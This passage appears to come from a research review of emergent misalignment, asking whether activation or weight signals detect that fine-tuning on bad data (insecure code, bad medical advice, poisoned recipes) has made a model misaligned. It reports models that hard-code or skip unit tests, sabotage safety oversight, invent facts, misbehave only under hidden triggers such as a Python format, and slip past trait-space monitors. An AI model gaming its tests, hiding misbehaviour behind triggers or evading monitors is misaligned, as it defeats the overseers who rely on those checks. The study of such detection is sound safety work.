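In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding solutions that cheat on their unit tests, the automatic checks that a program works. The solutions modified the tests, skipped them or hard-coded the expected answers. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a control model trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

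Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of an early warning. But other behavioural tests did detect a problem in the same model. It was more likely than the control to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, to sabotage safety oversight that got in the way of its objective, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended.

So the model was already behaving badly, but the main evaluation didn't test for that behaviour. This is good evidence that the feature can reveal harm that a particular test misses, but it doesn't show that the feature came before the harm. The feature also doesn't seem to explain all of the harm. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona direction increased both oversight sabotage and the fabrication of facts, but not the false confidence about missing tools.

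### A replication in small Llama models

In 2026, an independent researcher ran a similar comparison by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on medical advice of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. The researcher gave the same prompts to each model and to one trained only on good advice, then measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between their activations at layer 12, instead of selecting a feature.

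At a 5% dose, this distance was 28% of its full-dose value, and at 10% it was 45%. Judge models flagged a meaningful share of answers to open-ended questions only at the 100% dose. The researcher calls the conclusions exploratory because the computing budget was very small, and says tests on other models and other kinds of bad data would strengthen them.

The researcher doesn't report an important control, which is the distance between two models trained only on good advice with different seeds. If that distance were a quarter of the full-dose value, nearly all of the 28% could be due to chance.

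The geometry gives another reason to want this control. For a small angle θ,

cosine distance = 1 − cos θ ≈ θ²/2

If the angle grew in proportion to the dose, a 5% dose would produce 0.05² = 0.25% of the full-dose distance. The reported 28% is more than 100 times as large. Either the first few bad examples have a very large effect, or much of the measured distance has another cause. A constant difference between seeds wouldn't explain the rise from 28% to 45%, but ordinary variation between runs might.

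Cosine distance also doesn't show which way the activations moved. A model at a 5% dose could move away from the good-advice model without getting closer to the fully poisoned one. Projecting its activations onto the line between those two models would show whether it had moved toward the poisoned one. The toxic persona measurement avoids this problem because it measures movement along one fixed direction.

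The researcher then tried to improve the behavioural test by having an AI agent repeatedly rewrite the prompts. The aim was to lower the dose at which two judges both marked an answer at least 10 points worse than the good-advice model's. The best set of prompts lowered the average dose from about 91% to about 76%. The most useful changes included offering a choice between specific options, raising the stakes, and hinting that somewhat looser safety standards would be acceptable.

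With the optimised prompts, judges began to flag a meaningful share of answers at 50% harmful data instead of 100%. An existing set of questions about deception worked even better on the larger model. The internal measurement stayed the same, so better questions alone closed a good part of the gap between internal signals and behavioural tests.

### Misaligned answers at a 5% dose

Other experiments have found behavioural effects with a smaller share of bad data than Wang and colleagues did. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a dramatic fall in GPT-4o's safety and technical performance when 10% of the training data was incorrect. *Conditional misalignment* reports effects at an even smaller share, using a test that resembled the bad data.

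In that experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, with at least three seeds per mixture. They asked the usual eight questions 100 times each, with and without a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

| Model and prompt | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
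|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | below 0.4% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, Python format | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, standard | below 2.1% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Python format | 31.2% | 43.3% |

With the Python format, misaligned answers appeared even when only 5% of the data was insecure code, the same share at which the toxic persona feature rose in OpenAI's experiment. On the standard questions, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly safe when 90% of the data was insecure code.

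However, the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so a request for code in the training data could be followed by either kind of answer. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, only the bad examples involved code, which made it easy for the model to misbehave only in coding contexts.

*Conditional misalignment* also describes mixtures whose good and bad examples look more alike. All the examples were recipes, and those for fish dishes contained poison while the rest were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to a matching message that didn't mention fishing. Even in these mixtures, the model could distinguish the bad examples from the good ones by the type of dish.

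This kind of concealment can also happen at high doses of harmful data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on harmful examples that all contained a trigger, with no harmless data. The models still gave nearly all their misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger. A score of zero on general questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, whatever dose it was trained on.

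Internal signals may still have a practical advantage. A developer has to know what is wrong with the bad data to write a test that resembles it, whereas Wang and colleagues' feature rose on general prompts. But if a model misbehaves only when asked for Python, its activations on general prompts might look normal too. Dubiński and colleagues didn't measure any internal signals, so measuring the toxic persona feature in their models, with and without the Python format, would test this.

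The lowest dose that a test can detect may not be a single number. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, misaligned answers to some questions peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then became less common. Results from six seeds at three of the doses suggest that this pattern wasn't noise.

### Why a low dose is not an early step

A graph of OpenAI's results could easily be mistaken for a timeline, with the feature rising on the left and misalignment following on the right. But each dose is a separate finished model, so the graph can't show which changed first. The following invented onsets would produce the same kind of graph:

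| Dose | Feature rises | Misaligned answers appear |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | step 80 | never |
| 75% | step 40 | step 30 |

Here the feature detects a much smaller dose, yet in the only run that becomes misaligned, it rises 10 steps after the behaviour changes.

Counting bad examples is one way to convert dose into training time, but it assumes that only their number matters. Wang and colleagues normally trained on batches of 64, so a run with 75% bad data would contain about 48 bad examples per step. It would reach 300, the total in a 5% run, in its seventh step. If the assumption held, the finished 5% model would resemble the 75% model at about step 7.

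But the harmless examples matter too. When Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1% within 35 steps of four examples each. A 5% mixture contains 5,700 harmless examples, which could undo much of the damage as training goes on. *Conditional misalignment* also notes that a 10% mixture gave no misaligned answers on the standard test, although comparable amounts of insecure code alone had produced detectable misalignment.

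Evidence about timing has to come from checkpoints within a run. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, evaluated every checkpoint and found that hallucination rose early in training on medical data. This is the right design for studying the order of changes, but it compares different kinds of behaviour.

### Early sign of harm, or only of bad data?

If a model trained on 5% bad data would never behave badly, the rise in the feature doesn't show that the signal detects safety loss early. It only provides information about the training data, which could still help a developer clean a dataset.

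Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the feature does more than detect wrong answers. When they trained GPT-4o on mistakes written by people, including vulnerable code from public repositories and poor maths solutions, the feature barely rose, and the models gave almost no misaligned answers as long as they remained coherent.

After Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on correct health advice, its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, but the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. This might be a harmless trace of the earlier training, or it might reflect misbehaviour that the 44 prompts no longer bring out, like the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues could still trigger after retraining on harmless conversation.

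In steering experiments, Nadaf added persona directions to a model with no fine-tuning. Stronger injections produced more misaligned answers, while random directions had little effect. A small rise in the internal signal could therefore mean a small increase in misbehaviour that an ordinary test would miss. But the trend across the whole range of injection strengths doesn't show whether the weakest injections have any effect.

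Researchers could start by testing the 5% models with many more answers, prompts that resemble the bad data, and a continuous measure such as Haseeb and Tahir's ΔS. They could also train the same models for longer to see whether they become misaligned. Training with several seeds at every dose, including zero, would show how much the signal varies by chance.

The most informative experiment would keep the amount of harmful data fixed and vary how much damage it does. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others. It identified them with data attribution, which estimates how much each training example affects a model. A researcher could build two training mixtures with 5% bad examples, using the most influential ones in the first and the least influential in the second, and confirm with sensitive behavioural tests that the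 first does more damage. A signal that tracks harm should rise more with the first mixture. If it rises equally with both, it is probably detecting bad data regardless of how much harm the data does.

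## Within one training run, does the internal signal move first?

In the most direct test so far, an alarm based on activations usually went off at the same checkpoint at which misaligned behaviour crossed its threshold. Two other studies found internal changes that seemed to precede changes in output, but one shows this for a single model and dataset, and in the other no model lost any safety. When harmful training data caused the loss of safety, internal signals and behaviour changed together.

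### How the trait-space monitor works

Nghiem and colleagues directly tested whether the internal signal moves first within a training run. Their monitor projects activations onto seven frozen trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

Every 10 training steps, the model processes the 115 neutral prompts. There are 25 each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual topics, plus 15 that put some pressure on the model, such as a demand that it just agree. This gives seven drift measurements, one for each direction.

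A regressor predicts the misalignment rate from those seven numbers. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts checkpoints through a series of yes-or-no tests on the drift numbers. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate forest for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 12 runs per model. The training data were insecure code, bad medical advice, grade-school maths, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant sometimes complies with harmful requests.

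They used only these calibration runs to choose the 6% threshold, which applies to both the predicted and the measured rate. A 5% threshold scored slightly higher (93.6% against 93.4%) on their preferred measure, which penalises false alarms more than misses, but it would have missed 16.0% of dangerous checkpoints instead of 8.4%.

They then tested the monitor on three datasets that the forests had not been trained on: risky financial advice; subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice; and number sequences with sinister associations. Fine-tuning four models on each dataset with three seeds gave 36 runs of 13 readings each. To measure behaviour, they asked each checkpoint 72 questions, once each, and GPT-4o scored the answers.

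### How well it detects misalignment

The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Its AUC (which the paper calls AUROC) was 0.989. The table compares it with monitors that used other inputs:

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait projections | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
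| Seven main components of the activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| The single axis along which runs varied most | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of directions matters. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with seven unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With seven random directions, it missed 43.9%. The monitor doesn't need all seven traits, though, because honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together led to the same decisions as the full set.

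The results also depend on the regressor. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. Ridge regression, which can only add up weighted drift numbers, missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1%. The headline figures are therefore the best of three versions. The comparison is still favorable to most of the rival inputs, because each of those is shown in whichever version missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints in the test.

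The 2.0% false-alarm rate also includes many easy cases. No model fine-tuned on the number sequences went above 6%, so those sequences account for all 12 safe runs and 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. The other 95 safe checkpoints come from runs that became dangerous at some point. All five false alarms were among those 95, a rate of about 5%. This is still good detection, and it holds for data the monitor wasn't fitted on.

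### When the alarm goes off

The monitor detected dangerous runs well but usually gave no early warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behavioural crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The mean lead time was +0.4 steps and the median was zero, with individual runs ranging from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. Nghiem and colleagues describe the monitor as primarily concurrent and recommend it as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to test. In their introduction, they put the result more favourably, saying that the alarm fired at or before the crossing in 20 of 24 runs, but that count includes the 16 runs where the two coincided.

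The paper breaks down the errors by model and dataset, and combining that breakdown with the timing results shows where the eight exceptions were:

| Model and training data | Lead times of the three seeds, in steps |
|---|---|
| Llama, risky financial advice | +10, +10, +10 |
| Qwen, risky financial advice | +20, 0, −10 |
| Gemma, subtle misinformation | −10, −10, −10 |
| Each of the other five combinations | 0, 0, 0 |

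The paper reports a mean lead of 3.3 steps for Qwen on financial advice. That average combines one run with a clear lead, one with none and one in which the alarm was late.

The Llama and Gemma results are more consistent, since all three seeds agree, but calibration error could produce the same pattern. If Llama's forest predicts slightly too high a rate for financial advice, its alarm will always come early on that dataset, and if Gemma's predicts slightly too low a rate for misinformation, its alarm will always come late. Both could happen even if the activations and the behaviour change at the same time.

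If we treat the eight combinations as independent, the mean lead has a standard error of about 2 steps, so an average lead of even one full checkpoint would be hard to reconcile with these runs.

### How much this test can show

The behavioural side of the comparison is noisy. With 72 answers, a checkpoint crosses 6% when five are misaligned. If the judge discards enough answers as refusals, code or nonsense to leave 66 or fewer, four are enough. With 72 usable answers, a checkpoint would have about a 16% chance of being labelled dangerous if its true misalignment rate were 4%, and about a 31% chance of being labelled safe if the true rate were 8%. This matters less if the rate jumps well past 6% between two readings, but chance could easily make the measured crossing one checkpoint too early or too late.

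Nghiem and colleagues checked their labels with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified all 36 runs the same way. They checked only the final checkpoint of each run, when most of the dangerous runs were probably well above the threshold. The check therefore doesn't show whether the two judges would agree about when each run crossed it.

In an average run, no signal could have led behaviour by much more than 40 steps, also limiting what this comparison could show. The 24 dangerous runs contain 217 dangerous checkpoints, an average of about nine out of 13 per run, so behaviour typically crossed the threshold after about four readings.

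The more basic limitation is that the forests learned to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint. If an activation pattern reliably appeared 20 steps before misaligned answers, the calibration data would pair that pattern with a low misalignment rate, and the forest would learn to predict a low rate from it. A monitor fitted this way therefore tends to hide early changes in the activations. The timing result applies only to this alarm, and some component of the activations may still have changed before the answers did.

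In the LoRA runs on subtle misinformation, raw drift along the dominant axis kept growing until about step 60. The measured misalignment rate typically crossed the 6% threshold before then, after the activations had already been moving for some time. But the true rate may have been rising below the threshold throughout that period. Under full fine-tuning, the drift had already levelled off by step 10, so readings every 10 steps couldn't show which moved first.

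Nghiem and colleagues also trained the four models for 626 steps on a larger set of risky financial advice, using a simpler alarm based on the dominant axis and the step number. The alarm missed no dangerous checkpoints, so it never went off after the misalignment rate had crossed 6%. It first went off at step 20 for Mistral, 50 for Llama and Gemma, and 100 for Qwen. The paper plots the misalignment rates but doesn't list when they crossed 6%, so it gives no lead times for these runs.

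### Weight drift that runs ahead of the safety score

The best case for an internal lead involves harmless training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and followed its weights at every step. (They are a different group from the OpenAI team behind the toxic persona feature.)

They first built reference directions in weight space. They got two danger directions by fine-tuning the starting model on harmful answers from two datasets and subtracting the starting weights each time. For the safety direction, they trained the model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. They then projected the cumulative weight change at each step onto each direction.

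At first the weights moved quickly, and the projection onto the danger directions rose from 0 to 6.0. Meanwhile the safety score, which comes from a reward model that rates the answers, fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. Then the drift slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1.0. Wang, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a safety basin, a region around the original weights in which the model tolerates changes and beyond which safety collapses.

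A developer watching the projection would have seen a large change while the model was still mostly safe. The safety score is continuous, unlike a 6% rule, so its slow initial decline can't come from a threshold on the share of bad answers. The reward model might still respond unevenly, for example by giving almost the same score to a firm refusal and a hesitant one.

The pattern also resembles the theory of Springer and colleagues, in which damage grows with the square of the movement along sensitive directions. If a projection of 6 lowers safety by one point, a projection of 12 would lower it by four. If the projection ended well below 12, safety fell more steeply than the theory implies.

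In this run, however, the safety score fell by one point during the first phase, while the weights were moving. In the plot, the two are related by a curve rather than a straight line, which is compatible with both starting to change at the first step. An alarm on the projection could still be useful, but only if developers know how far the weights drift in runs that stay safe.

The choice of reference directions may also explain part of the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made the danger directions by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and the safety direction by preference training. Training on Dolly is also supervised fine-tuning, so the projection onto the danger directions may have grown partly because the training methods matched, and the projection onto the safety direction may have stayed near zero because they differed. A third direction,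 made by supervised fine-tuning on answers that leave safety intact, would separate the effect of the training method from a real move toward danger.

There is some evidence that the danger directions affect safety. When the researchers pushed the starting model's weights along them, without further training, the model became less safe the further they pushed. But the two-phase trajectory they describe comes from one model and one dataset, and they don't report how much it varies between seeds.

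### An early burst in the shape of the activations

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on conversations chosen to make them more helpful, more harmless or both. At each checkpoint, they ran the same 750 prompts through the model. The hidden state at the last token of each prompt is a point in a high-dimensional space, so each checkpoint gives a cloud of 750 points.

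Persistent homology describes the shape of such a cloud. It joins any two points within a distance ε of each other and records when separate pieces merge and when loops appear and fill in as ε increases. For example, if three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 4, the first two join when ε reaches 1, and the third joins them when ε reaches 3. If training moves the third point to 3, the second merger happens at 2 instead. A barcode lists all these distances. The change in the barcode between two checkpoints measures how much training has rearranged the cloud.

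Malhotra and colleagues saved checkpoints every 5 steps in the early part of training. The rearrangement rose to a peak, near step 20 in Gemma-3-1B, and then fell quickly. To check that the timing was real, they shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recalculated the share of the change that fell in the first third of training. That share was larger in the true order than in the shuffled orders for 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal.

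They compared this with how fast the models' next-token probabilities were changing. The internal rearrangement peaked no later than the change in outputs, and in several cases slightly earlier. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a lead, and the output measure is fair because it is continuous.

The burst carries almost no information about safety. The helpful, harmless and mixed runs were statistically indistinguishable during the early phase (p = 0.92) and separated only later in training, so an alarm based on the burst would go off in every run. Simpler measurements, such as how far the centre of the cloud had moved, also detected the initial burst.

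Comparing peaks may not show which measure moved first, because a peak marks when a measure changes fastest, which can be well after it starts to change. Two measures could start to change at the same step and peak at different ones.

None of the training goals was meant to damage safety, either. Three of the models were base models that refused only 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout, so their refusal rates could not fall much further. In the fourth, Phi-3, refusals rose during training. Malhotra and colleagues show that activations can be reorganised a great deal while refusal rates hardly change, but not what happens before a model becomes unsafe.

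### Signals that move with behaviour

When the training data are openly harmful, models stop refusing so quickly that there is hardly time for a warning. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmful examples. They used a simplified logit margin, the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the answer. "I" usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot".

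They compared this score with the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers without using a standard refusal phrase. On all three models, the score began to drop when attack success began to rise. At the start of training, "I" was the most likely first word for every harmful prompt in the two Llama models and for about 85% in Qwen. "Sure" replaced it for almost all prompts within 10 to 15 steps in Llama-3.1 and Qwen, and within 20 to 25 steps in Llama-2.

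This is compatible with the earlier worked example, in which a logit margin led the compliance rate by 115 steps purely because of thresholds. The average margin in that example took 300 steps to fall from 3 to 0. If it had fallen in 15 steps, the lead would have been about 6 steps, which is easy to overlook on a plot. Hu and colleagues didn't define onsets or match false-alarm rates, so their curves don't rule out a lead of a few steps.

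Their score responds specifically to harmful content. It dropped sharply when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on a single harmful example and stayed fairly stable when they used a single harmless one. They also tried harmful answers that all began with "I can help with this", which might have kept the logit of "I" high while the model became unsafe. The logit of "Sure" still rose significantly, even though the training answers no longer began with that word.

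*RefusalGuard* reports a similar result for activations. It follows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during training on only 10 harmful examples, which raised attack success to 69–75% on three benchmarks. Over the course of training, harmful prompts activated the original refusal directions less, and the directions themselves rotated away from their starting orientation. The paper notes that these changes closely tracked the rise in attack success.

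It also measures something it calls interference, the share of the next training update that falls within the refusal directions. If Δh is the change that the update would make to a hidden state, and Δh_ref is the part of it within the space spanned by those directions, then

interference = ‖Δh_ref‖ / ‖Δh‖

An update unrelated to refusal would score close to zero. A random change to a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, with a refusal space of, say, four directions, has an expected score of about √(4/4096), or 0.03. In the experiment, interference rose sharply.

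Of these signals, interference has the strongest theoretical reason to move first, because it is calculated from the gradient, so it describes a change that hasn't happened yet. But this guarantees a lead of only one step, and the paper doesn't test whether interference predicts attack success any further ahead. Interference also doesn't depend on the sign of the change, so an update that strengthened refusal would raise it as much as one that weakened refusal.

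How quickly safety is lost probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Ten or a hundred harmful examples can remove refusal within a couple of dozen steps, and no signal can lead by longer than that. Harmless data tend to erode refusal more slowly, which leaves more time for a warning, and ordinary developers would most need one in this case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw the weights change first with harmless data, but their evidence comes from a single trajectory.

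### Is there a sudden internal transition?

An abrupt internal change just before a model became misaligned would be an ideal warning. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported something close to this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They used a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA. Its weight update is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so for any input, the adapter can push its layer's output only along a single line. By following the column during training, they could see when that line changed direction. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and Soligo's team found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes.

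Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. They took the adapter's vector v at step t and compared the path just before that step with the path just after it:

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The cosine is −1 when training moves in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 when training reverses. A spike therefore suggests a sudden turn. It can also mean that training has nearly stopped, because the cosine averages about 0.5 once a vector is only fluctuating around a fixed point. For this reason, Rao and colleagues left out steps at which the vector had barely moved.

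They found a spike at around step 200 of the first phase of training, but it didn't line up with the misalignment rate. The spike didn't come back when they trained the same model on good advice and on bad advice again. Instead, the cosine rose and fell in waves through every phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that no internal transition consistently predicted the onset of misalignment.

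This is a fair warning against relying on the spike, but not a clean refutation. The spike appeared in runs with a rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores that Rao and colleagues cite against it come from runs with a much larger adapter on all the target matrices. They also report that when they trained the model with the small adapter on bad advice a second time, it stayed aligned at first. If the cosine plots come from those runs, we shouldn't expect a second spike, because there was no second episode of misalignment for it to precede.

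Their description of the first phase may be stronger evidence against early warning. They report that misaligned answers increased as soon as training on bad advice began. If so, a spike at step 200 would have come after the behaviour had changed. They saved the adapter every 5 steps but mainly tested behaviour at every 25th checkpoint, so the exact order is uncertain.

The same paper shows how a dataset can create a sudden change. When Rao and colleagues switched to fine-tuning the misaligned model on good financial advice, it seemed to recover after 5 steps, or 40 examples. They noticed that the good answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the realigned model misaligned again.

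Answer length can distort internal signals too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed a score for how strongly each training example pushes the weights towards unsafe behaviour, and found that short answers scored higher even when they didn't do more damage. They corrected this by rescaling every update to the same size. A timing experiment that compares good and bad data should therefore match answer lengths. Otherwise, differences in length could affect both the signal and the behaviour.

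### An early sign in behaviour

A model's outputs could also provide an early warning. *Emergent Misalignment* scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct every two steps for behaviours including hallucination and "evil", and found that hallucination rose early during medical training. If that rise reliably precedes malicious answers, a developer could watch for false statements without access to activations.

But bad medical advice consists of false statements, so a model that starts to make things up may simply be learning its training task. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, learning the task also came before misalignment. Hallucination would be a useful warning only if it rose more in runs where the model later becomes malicious than in runs where it learns equally false but harmless material.

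Nghiem and colleagues report limited evidence that a broader behavioural test can pick up changes their monitor misses. They gave every checkpoint 140 prompts, 20 for each of the seven traits, graded each answer on a three-point scale, and averaged the grades. For three of the four models, the monitor flagged nearly all the checkpoints at which this average had fallen by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen, it missed about 21% of them. At nearly all the checkpoints it missed, the usual misalignment rate was also low (below 6%).

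In Qwen, an average over many graded answers showed a decline that neither the activations nor the standard test had flagged. The paper doesn't report whether those checkpoints came before the alarm or in runs where it never went off, and the cut-off of 0.1 wasn't set to give the same false-alarm rate. Still, a claim that an internal signal moves first should be tested against a behavioural measure like this one as well as the 6% rule.

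### The studies compared

Six of these studies compare an internal signal with behaviour or output during training:

| Study | Internal signal | Behaviour or output | Checkpoint spacing | Seeds | Order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues | Seven trait projections | Misaligned answers to 72 questions, 6% threshold | 10 steps | 3 | Same checkpoint in 16 of 24 runs, signal earlier in 4 and later in 4 |
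| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Weight drift along danger directions | Safety score from a reward model | Every step for the weights | One trajectory described | Fast drift while safety falls slowly, then a collapse in safety |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Change in the shape of the activation cloud | Change in next-token probabilities | 5 steps early on, up to 50 or more later | 3 for three of the four models | Signal peaks at the same time or slightly earlier, without any loss of safety |
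| Hu and colleagues | Logit of "I" minus logit of "Sure" | Attack success rate | Not given with the plots | Not given with the plots | Together |
| *RefusalGuard* | Strength and rotation of refusal directions | Attack success rate | Not given with the plot | Not given with the plot | Together |
| Rao and colleagues | Sudden turns in the LoRA adapter | Misaligned answers to eight questions | 5 steps for the adapter, every 25th checkpoint for behaviour | Not given | No consistent relationship |

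## When does an internal signal mislead?

An internal signal can change in a model that stays safe, stay the same in a model that has become harmful, or track something unrelated to safety, such as the topic of a prompt.

### Drift in harmless runs

Harmless training can move a model's activations a long way. Nghiem and colleagues measured this with their matched extreme-sports data, in which each prompt has one story that endorses recklessness and a safety-conscious one written by GPT-4o. They fine-tuned their four models on 1,000 stories of each kind, with three seeds, and applied the monitor they had calibrated on other data. The table shows results for the finished models, where drift is the overall size of the change in the seven trait projections.

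| Model | Harmless drift as a share of dangerous drift | Misaligned answers after dangerous / harmless stories | Monitor's prediction for dangerous / harmless stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 72% | 22.2% / 0% | 16.3% / 3.4% |
| Qwen | 65% | 7.4% / 0.5% | 6.4% / 2.5% |
| Mistral | about 36% | 26.4% / 0% | 14.7% / 4.3% |
| Gemma | about 31% | 21.7% / 0% | 16.3% / 0.6% |

Llama's harmless runs drifted slightly further than the dangerous runs of the other three models, so no single drift limit would work for all four. Within each model, though, the dangerous runs drifted further than the harmless ones. A limit set for Llama alone could therefore separate its harmless finished models from its dangerous ones, but only if the developer knew how far harmless training on similar data moves Llama. Such a limit would also delay the alarm, because a dangerous run would not trigger it until its drift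 exceeded the harmless range.

The full seven-number profile adds information about which traits changed. With it, the monitor's predicted misalignment rate for Llama's harmless runs was 21% of its prediction for the dangerous ones. Across all 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. The six it missed had true misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, close to the threshold. Four of them were from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

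How the monitor combines the seven numbers also matters. A ridge regression using the same profile ranked every dangerous Mistral checkpoint above every safe one, so the profile contained the right information. But the regression also put all 45 safe checkpoints over the 6% threshold, which made the alarm useless.

This control is the best evidence that the monitor responds to harmful content as well as to training in general. However, the two sets of stories come from different sources, so differences in length or style could account for some of the gap in drift.

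The profile also stops helping in some longer runs. Nghiem and colleagues trained the four models for 626 steps on 5,000 Alpaca examples, and misalignment stayed below 6%. An alarm based only on drift along the dominant axis flagged about 69% of these harmless checkpoints. Adding the step number and calibrating on another long harmless run reduced false alarms to zero in three models and 2.8% in Gemma. But the same kind of alarm, using the full profile instead of the single axis, flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints and 47% of Qwen's.

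Even the better alarm was sensitive to the choice of cut-off. It went off when it estimated at least a 50% chance that the checkpoint was dangerous. A 40% cut-off would have flagged a quarter of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and a 60% cut-off would have missed about a quarter of Llama's dangerous ones in the matching runs on financial advice. A developer who plans long runs therefore needs long harmless runs to calibrate the alarm, whichever projections it uses.

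### Misaligned models that set off no alarm

A missed alarm is worse than a false one if the developer tests behaviour only when the alarm goes off. The monitor's miss rate was about 22% under full fine-tuning, but it did much worse in some runs. Of the 83 dangerous checkpoints it missed, 30 came from three Qwen runs on risky financial advice. By the end of those runs, the models gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time.

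Under full fine-tuning, the monitor's predictions were generally too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% cut misses to 8.9%, with false alarms at 2.6% of safe checkpoints. But Nghiem and colleagues picked that threshold using behavioural results from the same runs, which a developer wouldn't have, so 8.9% is an optimistic estimate for a new run.

A monitor that Nghiem and colleagues calibrated on the four smaller models transferred unpredictably to two models with 14 billion parameters. In Phi-4, it caught all 49 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 7.4% of the safe ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. After they recalibrated it on fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-14B, it missed nine of the 55 (16.4%) and raised no false alarms.

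Ridge regression, the weakest version in the main test, transferred much better to Qwen2.5-14B, missing 19 of the 55. One possible reason is that a random forest can only average the misalignment rates in its training data, whereas ridge regression can extrapolate to unfamiliar drift values. A monitor's accuracy on familiar models therefore poorly predicts how well it will transfer. Before relying on an alarm for a new model, a developer could fine-tune a copy on data known to be harmful and check that the alarm goes off.

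The worst failure involved models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. In nine test runs, the original monitor never went off, even when Nghiem and colleagues tried thresholds from 5% to 30%. This is probably because a model that starts out misaligned and stays that way may show almost no drift.

Recalibration didn't fix this. At thresholds up to 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, safe or dangerous. With both the alarm and the definition of "dangerous" set at a 22% misalignment rate, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. But a model with a rate just below 22% can do a lot of harm.

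The obvious remedy is to test the starting model's behaviour before training. The test would need to cover more than the usual questions, because earlier fine-tuning can leave misbehaviour that only certain prompts trigger.

### Refusal can disappear while recognition of harm remains

Some internal representations hardly change when fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, although we might expect them to change first if fine-tuning wears down the internal structure behind safe behaviour. For instance, Cao and colleagues' classifier still identified harmful requests in models that had stopped refusing them.

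Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template's closing tokens. When the model accepted a harmful request, its hidden state resembled those for refused harmful requests at the first position, but those for accepted harmless requests at the second. So the earlier position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse.

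To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao, Huang and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although that direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families.

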